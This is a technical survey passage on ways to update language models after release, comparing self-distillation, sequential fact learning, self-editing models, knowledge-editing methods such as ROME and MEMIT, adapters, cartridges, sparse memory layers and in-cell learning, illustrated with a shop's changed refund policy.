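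Suppose the student writes "You have 30 days from delivery." The teacher, which has the new policy in its context, gives "14" a high probability after "You have" and gives most of the other words about the same probability as the student does. Training therefore mostly changes the student's prediction of the number. Researchers call this on-policy training because the student is trained on answers it generated. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from another source is off-policy.

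The loss is

L(θ) = KL( p_θ(· | x) ‖ p(· | x, c) ) = E[ log p_θ(y | x) − log p(y | x, c) ]

where E is the average over answers y that the student writes. This is called reverse KL because the student's probabilities come first. Forward KL puts the teacher's first. Although the theory in the paper points to reverse KL, forward KL worked best in its experiments.

The two can differ on which student is better. In this invented example, student A nearly always uses one of the teacher's two wordings, while student B uses both but is often wrong.

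| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "14 days" | 50% | 98% | 35% |
| "two weeks" | 49% | 1% | 35% |
| "30 days" | 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Forward KL | – | 1.57 | 0.31 |
| Reverse KL | – | 0.62 | 0.78 |

Forward KL weights each difference by the teacher's probabilities, so it penalizes A heavily for giving too little probability to "two weeks". Reverse KL weights each difference by the student's probabilities, so it penalizes B for giving probability to "30 days", an answer the teacher almost never produces.

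Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which their model with 7 billion weights had not seen in training. After self-distillation, the model answered 89% of questions correctly in every detail, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning and 9% after training on the plain articles. On questions that needed the new facts only indirectly, such as which countries required humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98%, 80% and 7%. A frozen model with perfect retrieval, meaning it always received the right article, scored only slightly higher than the self-distilled model, at 91% and 100%.

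With self-distillation, the same model also learned three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones, while supervised fine-tuning damaged each skill as the next one began. Some loss of older abilities remained even with self-distillation. It needed about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and took four times as long. Its success depends on how well the model uses its context. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a version with 3 billion weights, but did better by four points in a version with 7 billion and by seven points in one with 14 billion.

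If the assistant still promises refunds to some upset customers with the rule in its context, the teacher will make the same mistake and the student will learn it. The student can also copy phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...". Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely prevented this in the experiments.

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) offers a theory of why self-distillation preserves more than supervised fine-tuning. It treats reasoning as a route through a graph, with many easy steps between similar states and a few hard steps between groups of states. The teacher's hint contains only the hard steps. In this model, self-distillation changes only the weights for choices where the hard steps begin, while supervised fine-tuning changes weights all along the route and can overwrite easy steps that another task needs.

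The proof assumes that tasks compete only over easy steps, which Uemura and Suzuki acknowledge is a strong assumption. It also assumes that the model can already reach the hard steps. Leaving the easy steps alone preserves any errors in them. It is unclear whether real updates are this sparse. In *RL's Razor*, updates from reward training looked sparse only because the computer stored the weights with too few digits to register small changes. With more precise numbers, the sparsity disappeared and performance was the same. That experiment didn't cover self-distillation, so it casts doubt on the explanation but doesn't refute it.

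### Twenty facts in a row

After changing its refund period, the shop may change its delivery charges next month and its opening hours later. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to earlier facts as a model learns new ones. In the main experiment, the researchers wrote twenty invented facts, one at a time, into Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the model before starting on the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Most of the facts contradicted what the model already knew, so it couldn't get them right by guessing.

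They compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples, each a rewording of the fact, a question and answer about it, a consequence of it or a contrast with the usual rule. The test questions were new. Some tested recall of the fact, while others required the model to use it, for example to decide whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the right conclusion, in this case that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepted answers that stated the fact without answering the question.

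After training on repeated statements of a single fact, the model scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. It could often recite the fact but not use it. Training on varied examples instead left a gap of only 3 or 4 points. Training on the repeated statement for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact. In a separate test, training on 24 different restatements and recall questions reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, although none of them showed the fact in use.

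The difference grew much larger over the sequence. After the twentieth fact, strict accuracy on the first nineteen was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried three forms of distillation, in which a teacher model had the fact in its context and the student did not. All three used the prompts from the varied examples. The student retained 13% when it learned from answers the teacher had written in advance (off-policy distillation). When it trained on its own answers (on-policy distillation), it retained 27% with forward KL and 31% with reverse KL. On-policy training therefore helped, as in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, but supervised fine-tuning on varied examples did better than all three.

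The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The varied answers came from Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model than the one in training, while the distilled model learned only from its own answers and served as its own teacher. Self-distillation was also weak in small models in the earlier study. But Qwen3-4B could usually state or use a fact when the fact was in its context (91% under lenient grading), so a poor teacher is probably not the whole explanation. For a single new policy, the shop might do better to commission good examples than to have the assistant teach itself.

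**Orthogonal adapters.** O-LoRA is meant to reduce forgetting by keeping updates from interfering with each other. It adds a penalty that pushes each new adapter to respond to different directions in the model's internal lists of numbers than earlier adapters do. In this experiment, the earlier adapters stayed separate and active. The penalty cut the overlap between adapters from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to establish a benefit. Merged adapters scored 45.6%. The overlap was tiny even without the penalty, so it was probably not the main cause of the forgetting. Two adapters can use different directions and still push the model towards different answers to the same question.

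**Later facts.** In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model on one original fact, then on ten others, and varied the training data for each part separately. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact after all the training.

| Original fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy by 37.6 points on average. The training data for the original fact made no clear difference. The shop could therefore teach the model the refund period carefully in March, and the model could still forget it in April after an update about delivery charges that lacked varied examples.

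The varied examples may also have helped because each update was smaller. Twenty-four steps on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on different examples, and the researchers didn't control for this. This explanation would fit the link between forgetting and the size of the shift in outputs.

The researchers also tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact, which measures how likely the model would be to produce that sentence. With repeated statements, three runs produced 54 cases in which the model gave no strictly correct answer to any question about a fact after the full sequence. In the median case, 69% of the increase in log-probability from learning the fact remained. Of the wrong answers in these cases, 68.8% contained material from a later fact. The model had often not lost the older fact entirely, and newer facts were interfering with its answers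 about older ones.

Giving a sentence a high probability is weaker evidence than answering a question correctly, and nobody showed that these facts could be recovered. The updates were also far from selective. Even with varied examples, the average score on a set of 100 unrelated tasks fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty facts. The model could still use much of what it was told. With the facts back in the context, it correctly answered 77.4% of the questions that required using them.

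### Models that plan their own updates

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, which trains a model to write the varied examples itself. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of the passage's implications. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the list and tests the copy on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage. The model then trains on the self-edits that led to the greatest improvement, so that it writes more like them.

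*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. SEAL, it notes, can choose only training data and settings such as the learning rate, while a fixed procedure changes the weights.

A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update and 33.5% after training on a passage alone. Adding implications that the model wrote, without first being trained to write them, raised the score to 39.7%. With SEAL, the model scored 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it scored with implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When the model learned 200 passages together, SEAL still gave the highest score, 43.8%.

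Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, where the model chose how to transform the examples and how long to train. It solved the test puzzle after 72.5% of its self-edits, compared with 20% without practice in writing them. The test used only eight evaluation puzzles, which the researchers selected because the small model could solve them with the right training. The result is evidence that a model can learn to choose useful settings, but it is only weak evidence of how the model would do on harder puzzles.

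SEAL rewards the model for learning the current passage but does nothing to preserve what it learned from earlier ones. Accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as the model made more updates. Evaluating each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds because it required training and testing a copy of the model. The method also needs questions with known answers to tell good updates from bad ones. The shop can easily write these for the refund period, but it would need whole test conversations for the promises.

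Self-Consolidating Language Models, or SCoL, add a penalty for forgetting. The training text stays fixed, and the model chooses where to put the change by naming up to 10 of its 28 blocks, or layers. During practice, it proposes ten selections for each passage. The program tries each one on a copy and computes

reward = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average loss of accuracy on earlier passages

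It keeps the best copy and goes on to the next passage. After 50 passages, it returns to the starting model and trains that model to favour the kinds of selection that received higher rewards.

Wang and colleagues tested the result on 100 new passages in sequence. The table shows accuracy just after each passage and accuracy on all the earlier passages at the end.

| Method | Just after learning | At the end |
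|---|---|---|
| No update | 28.17% | 28.17% |
| SEAL, one passage after another | 13.70% | 1.30% |
| SCoL without the forgetting penalty | 34.30% | 14.64% |
| SCoL | 35.40% | 20.46% |

SCoL retained far more than SEAL, and the penalty clearly helped. The updates helped with each passage at first, but SCoL's final score was almost eight points below that of the model with no updates.

Always updating the last ten layers gave 20.10% at the end, almost the same as SCoL, but only 28.78% just after learning. The learned selections therefore helped the model take in new passages more than they helped it keep old ones. SCoL did better than joint training on long documents of up to 32,000 tokens (42.3% versus 39.5%), but worse on documents up to twice that length (37.0% versus 41.5%).

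SCoL's choices became less varied with more practice. It produced 82 different selections for 100 passages after two rounds, but only five after four. In a version that chose smaller parts of the model, accuracy just after learning fell to 6.7% in the third round. Wang and colleagues therefore stopped after two rounds for their main results and left the loss of variety for future work.

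## Can one fact be changed without disturbing the rest?

Training on the new refund period also changed the three-weight assistant's answer about the price guarantee, because both answers used the same weight. Knowledge editing is meant to avoid this. It identifies which weights produce a particular fact and calculates the change that would make the model give a different answer. If this worked perfectly, the shop could change the refund period from 30 days to 14 without changing anything else in the model.

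### Where a model looks up a fact

Each transformer block has a feed-forward layer, a small network that follows attention and has two tables of weights. The first table turns a token's list of numbers into another list, called the key, k. The second, W, turns the key into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the token's list. The layer therefore works like a store of keys and values. For example, the words "Space Needle" produce a key whose value carries something like "in Seattle".

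Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for evidence of such a store in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They gave it the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal lists. They added random noise to the subject, "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle". Then they repeated the noisy run, restoring one recorded list each time, and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

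Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single list at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of a feed-forward layer recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts as the model processes the subject's name.

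### The rank-one edit

Their editing method, ROME, changes the second table in one such layer:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the table before the edit and W′ the table after it.
- k is the key for the subject. ROME averages it over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name.
- v is the new value. A program searches for a list that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's output, and penalises lists that alter how the model completes "[subject] is a".
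- C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which ROME estimates from a sample of Wikipedia. Its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the edit away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily.
- The mark ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a table of the simplest kind, with a rank of one, hence the name "rank-one edit".

The division at the end ensures that W′k is exactly v. For any other key q, the output changes by

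(v − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The fraction measures how much q overlaps with k. Suppose keys have only two numbers, and W and C are both the identity, which leaves every list unchanged. The refund period has the key (1, 0), and the edit gives it the value (0, 1). The update is then the column (−1, 1) times the row (1, 0), and the edited table turns any key (a, b) into (0, a + b).

The refund key now gives (0, 1), as intended. If delivery charges have the key (0, 1), at right angles to the refund key, their value stays at (0, 1). But if the price guarantee has the nearby key (0.8, 0.6), its value moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4), a shift 80% as large as the one made to the refund period. The more a key overlaps with the refund key, the more the edit changes its value.

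Some overlap is hard to avoid because ROME takes its key from the subject's name, so facts about the same subject have nearly the same key. If the shop uses its own name as the subject, its refund period, price guarantee and opening hours all have nearly the same key, and the new value has to preserve the old facts as well as add the new one.

### Measuring an edit

Researchers usually judge an edit by three measures, though the names vary from paper to paper. Reliability is how often the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit, such as "What is the refund period?" Generality is how often it gives the new answer to a reworded question, such as "How long do I have to send this back?" Locality is how often it keeps its old answers to unrelated questions. A fourth measure, portability, is whether the model can reason with the new fact.

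ROME scored 99.8% for reliability in its first test, on a question set called zsRE. A high reliability score doesn't show that an edit changed only the intended fact. Locality tests check for other changes, but they cover only a few unrelated questions and may miss damage elsewhere.

### Editing many facts

The shop might notice that its edit has damaged the price guarantee and make a second edit to repair it. In the two-number example, the second edit restores the guarantee but partly undoes the change to the refund period. An editor that calculates both changes together can get both facts right.

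| Key | Original value | After the refund edit | After a separate repair | Both calculated together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund period (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) | (0, 1) |
| Price guarantee (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Delivery charges (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.48, 0.52) | (1.33, −0.33) |

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, calculates many edits together and spreads them over several layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write its goal as finding the change Δ that minimises

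λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ hold those the editor wants to preserve. The two λs set the balance between storing the new facts and preserving the old associations. ROME's edit must produce the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT's can deviate from it to better preserve the rest.

AlphaEdit gives priority to the old facts. It multiplies the change Δ by a projection P that removes every direction the protected keys K₀ use, so that PK₀ = 0. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, and the protected keys keep their values however large Δ is. If the price guarantee is the protected key in the example, an exact edit of the refund period gives the last column of the table. The guarantee does not change, but the unprotected delivery charges change more than the refund period does. The keys in the example have only two numbers, so protecting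 one key leaves only one direction for the change. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves more directions, but every protected fact reduces how many remain.

GRACE and WISE leave W unchanged and store corrections beside the layer. GRACE keeps a list of keys with corrected values, and uses a correction when a new key is close enough to a stored one. WISE keeps an edited copy of the table, and a routing rule sends a question to the copy if it seems to concern an edited fact. Both methods need a rule for which questions a correction applies to. If the rule is too narrow, a reworded question about refunds gets the old answer, and if it is too wide, a question about the price guarantee gets the refund answer of 14 days.

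### Edits in realistic use

Many of the high scores for editing come from tests that give the model help it wouldn't have in use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds. First, the usual test replaces each wrong word with the right one before the model predicts the next. If the answer is "fourteen days" and the model starts with "thirty", the test substitutes "fourteen" and then counts "days" as correct if the model adds it. Second, the test cuts the output off at the length of the right answer, so "fourteen days, or sometimes thirty" would pass because only "fourteen days" is scored.

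Yang and colleagues tested edited models on questions the models had got wrong before editing. The models wrote complete answers, and another language model judged them. The table shows percentages for Llama-2-7b-chat's reliability, and for its locality after 1,000 edits in a row. Among the methods, FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and MEND uses a second trained network to turn a gradient into an edit.

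| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Locality after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 | 53.1 | 7.2 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 19.5 | 18.4 |

Single edits averaged 38.5% in the realistic test. After 1,000 edits, GRACE kept every unrelated answer but had hardly changed the answers it was meant to change. FT-M retained more than half of the new facts but lost most of the unrelated ones.

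Much of the drop came from what the models wrote after the right answer. In a separate test on Llama-3-8b, ROME scored 95.4% when the researchers cut the answers short and 47.8% when the model could continue until it stopped on its own. Some answers later contradicted themselves, while others kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". The repetition is a failure to stop, and the model may well have learned the fact. A customer could tolerate repetition more easily than an answer that gives two different refund periods.

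### What happens after thousands of edits

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested editors on about 506,000 questions drawn from real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, over five months in 2024. ROME and MEMIT broke the model within a few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy had fallen to the unedited model's level. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning did better, especially when the researchers blended each new adapter with what came before.

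Retrieval did best, although answering took up to twice as long. It had an advantage on the original questions because its store contained them with their answers, but it still answered 78.6% of reworded questions correctly.

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to how far the edited table drifts. An editor that ignores earlier edits protects only the original facts, so new edits can disturb old ones, as in the two-number example. They proved that the size of the table can then grow in proportion to the number of edits, t. If the editor also protects the keys of earlier edits, the size grows at most in proportion to log t. These are worst cases, but in the experiments the tables grew in the same order, and language ability declined as they grew.

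Their own method keeps a running record of edited keys and calculates each new key and target from the original model. For a single layer, the result is the same as making all the edits together. After 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, made one at a time using deliberately false facts, the model still gave 91.3% of the new answers. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only slightly, from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after all 10,000. However, the model gave the new answer to only 49.0% of reworded prompts, and locality, which measures how selective the edits are, was only 8.8%.

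Other recent editors also still work after many edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports strong results after 20,000 edits, and *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) went up to two million. UltraEdit calculates each change in one step and keeps running averages of the model's internal signals to keep the size of its updates steady as the model changes. After two million edits, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to 83.5% of the edited questions.

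The scores here also depend on the grading method. On zsRE, the same model scored 90.1% for reliability after 20,000 edits under the usual measure, but 52.9% when a language model judged its full answers. AlphaEdit scored lower than that model under the usual measure but higher under the judge, at 58.5%. Because of the cost, Gu and colleagues used the judge only on zsRE, so the result for two million edits relies on the usual, more lenient measure.

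An editor can also ruin a model while its edit scores stay normal. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with five combinations of model and method. In three of them, accuracy on MMLU fell to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout, and locality looked normal. (Anand estimated the statistics behind C from fewer samples than in the published settings, which may have hurt MEMIT and AlphaEdit.) The shop should therefore test an edited assistant on ordinary work as well as on refunds.

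### Ripple effects

When a fact changes, whatever follows from it should change too. If the refund period is 14 days, the last day to return something delivered on 1 March is 15 March, and a customer who has had a kettle for three weeks is too late. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. Some tests check them with chains of facts, and others use explicit logical rules, which *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) describes as laborious to write.

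Thede and colleagues tested whether models could combine pairs of updated facts. One pair was that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod, so a question might ask which company makes the product that podcasts are named after. UltraEdit raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on such questions from 26.4% to 35.6%, while the model's accuracy on the updated facts themselves reached 79.6%. The model could therefore often state facts that it failed to combine.

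This may be because ROME and similar methods attach the new value to the key that the model produces when it reads the subject's name. The question about podcasts never mentions the iPod, so the model has to recall it without reading its name, and may not produce the edited key at the edited layer. Retrieval has a similar weakness. In the study by Thede and colleagues, it found both facts for only 10% of the questions, and the models had trouble combining the facts even when both were in the context.

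Training on more than the bare fact seems to help. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) introduces new facts through stories and trains the model on questions that take several steps to answer. Over five batches of updates, the model kept most of what it had learned and reasoned with it better than models updated by rival methods. This agrees with what O'Neill and colleagues found about varied examples, but the method brings back training and its drawbacks.

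### From facts to dispositions

The refund period suits an editor because it has a subject and an answer. The assistant's habit of promising refunds to upset customers has neither, so no single name produces a key to edit. The shop could edit in a rule about promises, but the assistant might recite the rule without following it.

Researchers have also tried to edit more than facts. Yang and colleagues mention work that uses editing to reduce bias or to insert harmful content. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME and other editors to moral judgements, mainly in GPT-2 XL. It takes ROME's key from the last token of the phrase that describes an action, which treats the judgement as a fact about that action. This is some way from teaching a model how to behave when a situation is described in words that nobody listed in advance.

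Editing facts can, however, change a disposition by accident. Anand used unedited facts to study how a model chooses between its own memory and a document that contradicts it. Before editing, Qwen2.5-7B strongly favoured its memory in some cases and the document in others. After 1,000 edits with MEMIT, the spread of these preferences shrank by 38%. Anand then gave the model a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each question. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 45.4% afterwards.

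A cautious form of LoRA training on one fact at a time had nearly the same effect (47.1%), although it left the model's MMLU score unchanged. Random changes of the same size hardly affected how well the model's confidence separated right choices from wrong ones, so the edits themselves probably caused the effect. The test is harsher than normal use because every question came with conflicting documents. On a second model, the size of the effect varied threefold with the order of the edits.

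A single edit to the refund period may not cause this harm. But a shop that regularly edits its assistant and also gives it policy pages relies on the assistant to tell a current page from an old one. The shop can test this by putting both versions of a page in the context, including pages on subjects it has never edited.

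## Can an update be kept apart from the original weights?

Knowledge editing overwrites some of the model's weights, so undoing an edit requires a copy of the old ones. Other designs leave the released weights unchanged and store the update in a separate set of numbers, which the harness can load, replace or remove. Keeping the update separate makes it easier to remove, but doesn't limit which answers it affects while it is loaded.

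### Adapters for one user or task

The simplest way to keep an update separate is to train a LoRA adapter without merging it into the original weights. The adapter stays the same until the operator trains it again, and if the operator unloads it, the next answer comes from the released model. A company can therefore keep one set of original weights and load a different adapter for each customer or task. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apple already does this, with swappable adapters on a frozen model.

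No single number in an adapter means "14 days", so the shop has to load the adapter and ask the model questions to check what it learned. Some questions should be unrelated to refunds, because an adapter can lower the model's accuracy on other subjects. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, trained adapters on a long language textbook and then tested the model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. As they made the adapter larger, accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.3%.

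### Cartridges

A cartridge stores its lesson in the part of the model that normally holds the context. When a transformer processes a document, each attention layer computes a key and a value for every token, and the computer keeps them in a cache to avoid computing them again for each new word. To process a later token, attention compares that token's query, q, with all the keys and takes a weighted average of the values (leaving out a scaling factor):

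output = Σ exp(q · k_j) v_j / Σ exp(q · k_j)

For a model with 70 billion weights, the cache for a 128,000-token document takes up 84 GB. Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced the document's keys and values with a much smaller set, trained in advance, which they called a cartridge. The model's weights stay frozen, and the harness loads the cartridge in place of the document's cache.

The training is a form of self-distillation. The model takes one piece of the document at a time and writes questions and answers about it. The student, which has only the cartridge, learns to match the teacher, which has that piece in its context. Training changes only the cartridge's keys and values. With a cartridge trained to predict the document's text instead, the model could recite the document almost perfectly but did badly on other kinds of questions. O'Neill and colleagues found something similar when they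 trained weights on repeated statements.

Cartridges trained on self-generated questions matched the full documents on average while using 38.6 times less memory. Making them larger barely changed the model's MMLU score, which went from 54.7% to 54.3%. Training one for a model with 8 billion weights took about 30 minutes on eight high-end processors. That is worthwhile for a large retailer whose assistant uses the same long manuals thousands of times a day, but not for a shop with a two-page refund policy.

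A cartridge doesn't change during a conversation, and every new conversation can start with the same one. If the refund period changes, someone has to train the cartridge again. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, point out that when one cartridge covers a whole collection, changing one document means encoding the whole collection again. They tried a separate cartridge for each document instead.

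In one experiment, 20 cartridges were each trained on a different fictional patient's medical records, and the model answered multiple-choice questions with five options. With only the right cartridge loaded, it scored 73.6%. With all 20 loaded, it scored 26.0%, which was worse than the 37.5% it scored with no records at all. Hardalov and colleagues explain that the model had never learned to choose among cartridges trained separately.

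The attention formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a question about refunds scores 3 against a key in the refund cartridge. It might score 4 against a key in the delivery cartridge, because that cartridge wasn't trained to avoid matching refund questions. If these were the only two keys, the delivery cartridge would get e⁴ / (e³ + e⁴), or 73%, of the attention.

Training the 20 cartridges together, sometimes with irrelevant ones loaded alongside the right one, raised the score to 77.8% when all 20 were loaded. Eyuboglu and colleagues had earlier combined separately trained cartridges successfully, but only two at a time. Anyone who replaces one of many cartridges should therefore test the new one with the others loaded.

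Like an adapter, a cartridge is a set of numbers that nobody can read directly. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025), a preliminary study of how cartridges work, describes the keys as "routers". Even if the keys mainly direct attention, the owners could still find out whether the assistant's cartridge contains 14 days or 30 only by asking the assistant.

### Sparse memory layers

A sparse memory layer replaces one of the model's feed-forward layers with a very large table of slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the model finds the slots whose keys match best and mixes their values. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a table of a million slots, with four lookups per token and 32 slots per lookup. A lesson about refunds can then change a few hundred slots and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

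The difficulty is choosing those slots, because some of the ones that a sentence about refunds uses also help with grammar or general knowledge. Lin and colleagues borrowed a formula from document search. The score of slot i is

(share of the lesson's lookups that use i) × log[ (N + 1) / (n_i + 1) ]

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and n_i is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose N is 1,000. A slot that gets 2% of the lesson's lookups but appears in 900 ordinary batches scores 0.02 × log(1001/901), or about 0.002. A slot that gets 0.5% of the lookups but appears in only three ordinary batches scores about 0.028. Training changes the values in the highest-scoring slots, so the second slot is more likely to change.

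Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to models with 1.3 billion weights. The models' scores on a separate set of questions fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory training. The methods used different optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes. With the same optimiser for all three, sparse memory training still caused less forgetting, but its advantage was smaller.

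The updated values persist across sessions until someone changes them. The operator can restore an earlier state only if the old values were saved. The slots are somewhat easier to inspect than an adapter. Lin and colleagues could trace a fact to the slots shared by its rewordings and the test question, typically 100 to 500. This shows where the model uses the fact, but the values are still unreadable.

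The shop cannot simply attach such a layer to a finished model. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three feed-forward layers in an existing model of half a billion weights with memory layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the new layers on general conversations to repair it. They could then teach the memory layers new facts while keeping the rest of the model frozen, but the model no longer had all its original weights.

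### Modules that change during use

In test-time training, part of the model keeps learning as it processes text. *VisionHOPE* (2026), a paper on image models, describes one such design, Titans, as having a neural memory that learns during use in order to retain information over long contexts. A simple memory of this kind is a table H that changes whenever a new key k and value v arrive:

H_new = H + η(v − Hk)kᵀ

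This rule has nearly the same form as ROME's edit, except that the step size η usually moves the stored value only part of the way to the new one. Suppose every quantity is a single number, with H at 30, k at 1 and η at 0.5. One mention of "14 days" moves H to 22, and a second moves it to 18. The incoming text triggers these edits, so nobody has to request them. If a customer keeps repeating "60 days", the same rule moves the memory towards 60.

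Hope, a later design from Google, also learns how to update itself. *VisionHOPE* explains that its self-modifying part links five memories, which store content, produce the keys and values, and control how fast the model learns and how much it retains. *Nested Learning* (2025), the paper that introduced Hope, combines this part with a series of memory blocks that update at different frequencies. The self-modifying part has a flexible learning rule but little capacity, while the blocks have a simpler rule and more room for knowledge that should last.

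The operator decides when to reset these modules. If the harness restores the starting values after each conversation, the released model returns, but what the module learned is lost. If the harness saves the changed values, the lesson can last, but the harness has to keep a separate copy for each customer, or one customer's claims could affect another's answers. The memory consists of weights, so staff cannot read it as they could a file of notes.

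Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, warned in an interview with the company that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users. Updates can also be unstable within a single model. *VisionHOPE* reports that this happened with Hope's self-modifying updates in image models until the researchers limited the size of each step.

These modules are also hard to add to an existing assistant. In mid-2025, Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote that Titans and similar designs had to be trained from scratch, had not been tested in large models, and did worse than attention at recalling details. One version of Hope, published since then, keeps ordinary attention.

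### Writing into the rounding gap

In-cell learning stores the update in the precision that a model loses when it is compressed. Developers often publish models with 4 bits per weight, which allows only 16 codes. Each block of weights, typically 64, shares a scale, and a weight's code and scale together give its value. Compression rounds each original weight to the nearest available value. The range of numbers that round to the same value is called a cell.

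Liu and colleagues (not the group whose work on sequential editing appears earlier) described the method in a technical report in August 2026. The third version is dated 1 September. They leave the codes and scales alone and calculate the weights that the model uses as

w = ŵ + M · tanh(s · BAᵀ)

- ŵ is the released value of the weight.
- M is the distance from ŵ to the nearer edge of its cell.
- BAᵀ is the product of two thin tables, as in LoRA. These are the only numbers that training changes.
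- s is a fixed number, 40 in the main experiments.
- tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1.

Suppose the file stores a weight as 0.20, and everything from 0.15 to 0.25 rounds to that value. M is then 0.05. If training sets this weight's entry in BAᵀ to 0.0173, multiplying by 40 gives about 0.69, and the tanh of that is 0.6. The model therefore runs with 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.23, which still rounds to 0.20. If the entry became a hundred times larger, the weight would move closer to 0.25 but could not leave the cell. (In practice, the method also keeps a small margin at each edge, because computers store numbers with limited precision.)

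The rounding has to use the released scales. A block's scale depends on its largest weight, so recalculating the scale after training could change the codes of other weights in the block.

Rounding 0.23 back to 0.20 also removes the lesson, so the update has to be kept in a separate file containing A and B. For models with 27 to 31 billion weights, this file is 0.1 to 0.4 GB. It lasts from session to session, and removing it restores the released model exactly. It is no more readable than an adapter. The research version took twice as long to answer as the original model.

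An ordinary adapter also leaves the released file intact unless someone merges it into the weights. In-cell learning adds a fixed limit on how far each weight can move, and a way to check that limit. Anyone with the released file can round the updated weights and compare every code with the original. The check mostly succeeded, but in two long sequences on a smaller model, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell. The first attempt on a model with 8 billion weights failed because some cells were too narrow for the number format, so the researchers froze the affected weights.

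Liu and colleagues tested whether the method could add new facts to published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma, two families of freely available models. The updated models recalled 83–99% of a set of real facts, but the researchers did not check whether the three largest models could recall those facts before the update.

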